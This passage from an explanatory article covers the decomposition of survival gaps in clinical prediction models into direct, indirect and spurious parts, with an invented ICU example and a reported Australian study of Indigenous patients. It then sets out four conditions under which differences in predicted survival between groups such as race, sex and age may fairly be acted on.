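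The calculation mixes features of the two groups. For any choice of groups a, b and c, it estimates

S(t) = Σ over z, w of P(T > t | a, z, w) × P(w | b, z) × P(z | c)

where z is the background and w the illness. This is the survival of a population that has group c's background and group b's pattern of illness, but whose members otherwise fare like group a. Changing one letter at a time isolates each part of the gap.

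In an invented intensive care unit, 180-day survival is 98% for a younger patient from group B with mild illness. Survival is 10 percentage points lower for older patients, 15 points lower for severely ill patients and 2 points lower for members of group A. Older patients make up 30% of group A and 80% of group B, while severely ill patients make up 40% of group A and 20% of group B.

| Population | 180-day survival | Change |
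|---|---|---|
| Group A as it is | 87% | |
| Its members fare like group B's, given the same age and illness | 89% | +2 (direct) |
| It also has group B's share of severe illness | 92% | +3 (indirect) |
| It also has group B's ages, so it is now the same as group B | 87% | −5 (spurious) |

Both groups have a survival of 87%, so a test of equal predictions would show no problem. But at any given age, group A's survival is on average 5 percentage points lower than the other group's, and the overall rates match only because group A is younger.

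Plečko found a similar pattern among 249,958 patients, including 10,436 Indigenous patients, admitted to intensive care at 181 Australian hospitals between January 2023 and July 2024. Other patients had a survival advantage over Indigenous patients that grew during the first three weeks and then shrank. After 80 days, the data no longer showed a clear difference.

The parts were much larger than the total because they partly offset each other. More severe acute and chronic illness lowered Indigenous patients' survival by almost 3 percentage points after 50 days, and by more after 180, in a population where fewer than 10% died. The spurious and direct parts both raised their survival. The spurious part grew over time, probably because Indigenous patients were younger on admission, while the direct part levelled off after about 50 days. A similar analysis of readmissions to intensive care was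 too uncertain to support firm conclusions about the size of the effects.

These estimates assume that no important common cause is missing from the data. Plečko says that living in a remote area might be a missing cause, since it could affect both how ill people are on arrival and how they do after leaving hospital. The word "spurious" can also mislead. If Indigenous patients need intensive care at younger ages because serious disease starts earlier, or because fewer of them live to old age, their youth is a sign of disadvantage. The method can measure this part of the gap but cannot show that it is harmless.

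The method would be harder to apply to age. Ageing affects almost everything about a patient's health, so most of the gap would be a direct or indirect effect of age. The main background difference would be when people grew up, which affects, for example, how much they smoked. But in data from a single year, everyone of the same age was born at about the same time, so researchers cannot separate the effects of age from those of birth period. They would need records from several decades. They would also need to know which treatments doctors offered, because otherwise the direct effect would include the effects of poorer care as well as those of ageing.

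### When a difference may stand

The ethical arguments and the court cases suggest four conditions under which a model's users may act on a difference in predicted survival between groups:

1. The predictions match what happens to patients in each group.
2. The attribute adds information that the hospital could not reasonably get by measuring the patients themselves.
3. Acting on the difference does not prolong an injustice that helped to cause it.
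4. If acting on it costs people money or care that they need, the cost evens out over their lives.

The first two conditions are usually enough when a doctor only tells a patient the prognosis, provided that the prediction assumes the treatment the patient will actually get. Age easily meets both in a general population. Sex often does too, and the PREVENT equations use it to help identify who may benefit from prevention. Race often fails the second condition because hospitals can record income, illness and where a patient lives, which provide much of the same information.

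All four conditions matter when people use a prediction to decide who goes without. Charging women more for pensions meets the first condition but fails the fourth, because a woman pays more throughout her career. Using race to predict a shorter life, and so award lower damages, fails the third and fourth. But a higher predicted risk can bring extra care. If a model without race underestimates one group's risk of a heart attack, people in that group may miss treatment they need, so leaving race out can also prolong an injustice. Developers should first look for measurements that would explain the higher risk, and correct the prediction in the meantime.

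Age may still fail these conditions when patients are queuing for scarce treatment. Giving priority to the young can even out over a lifetime only if the rule lasts, and it evens out least for people who are already old when it starts. Giving priority to the old doesn't reliably even out either, because young patients who die waiting never benefit from it. The third condition is the hardest to check for age because it requires a record of the treatments that doctors did not offer older patients, which hospitals seldom keep.
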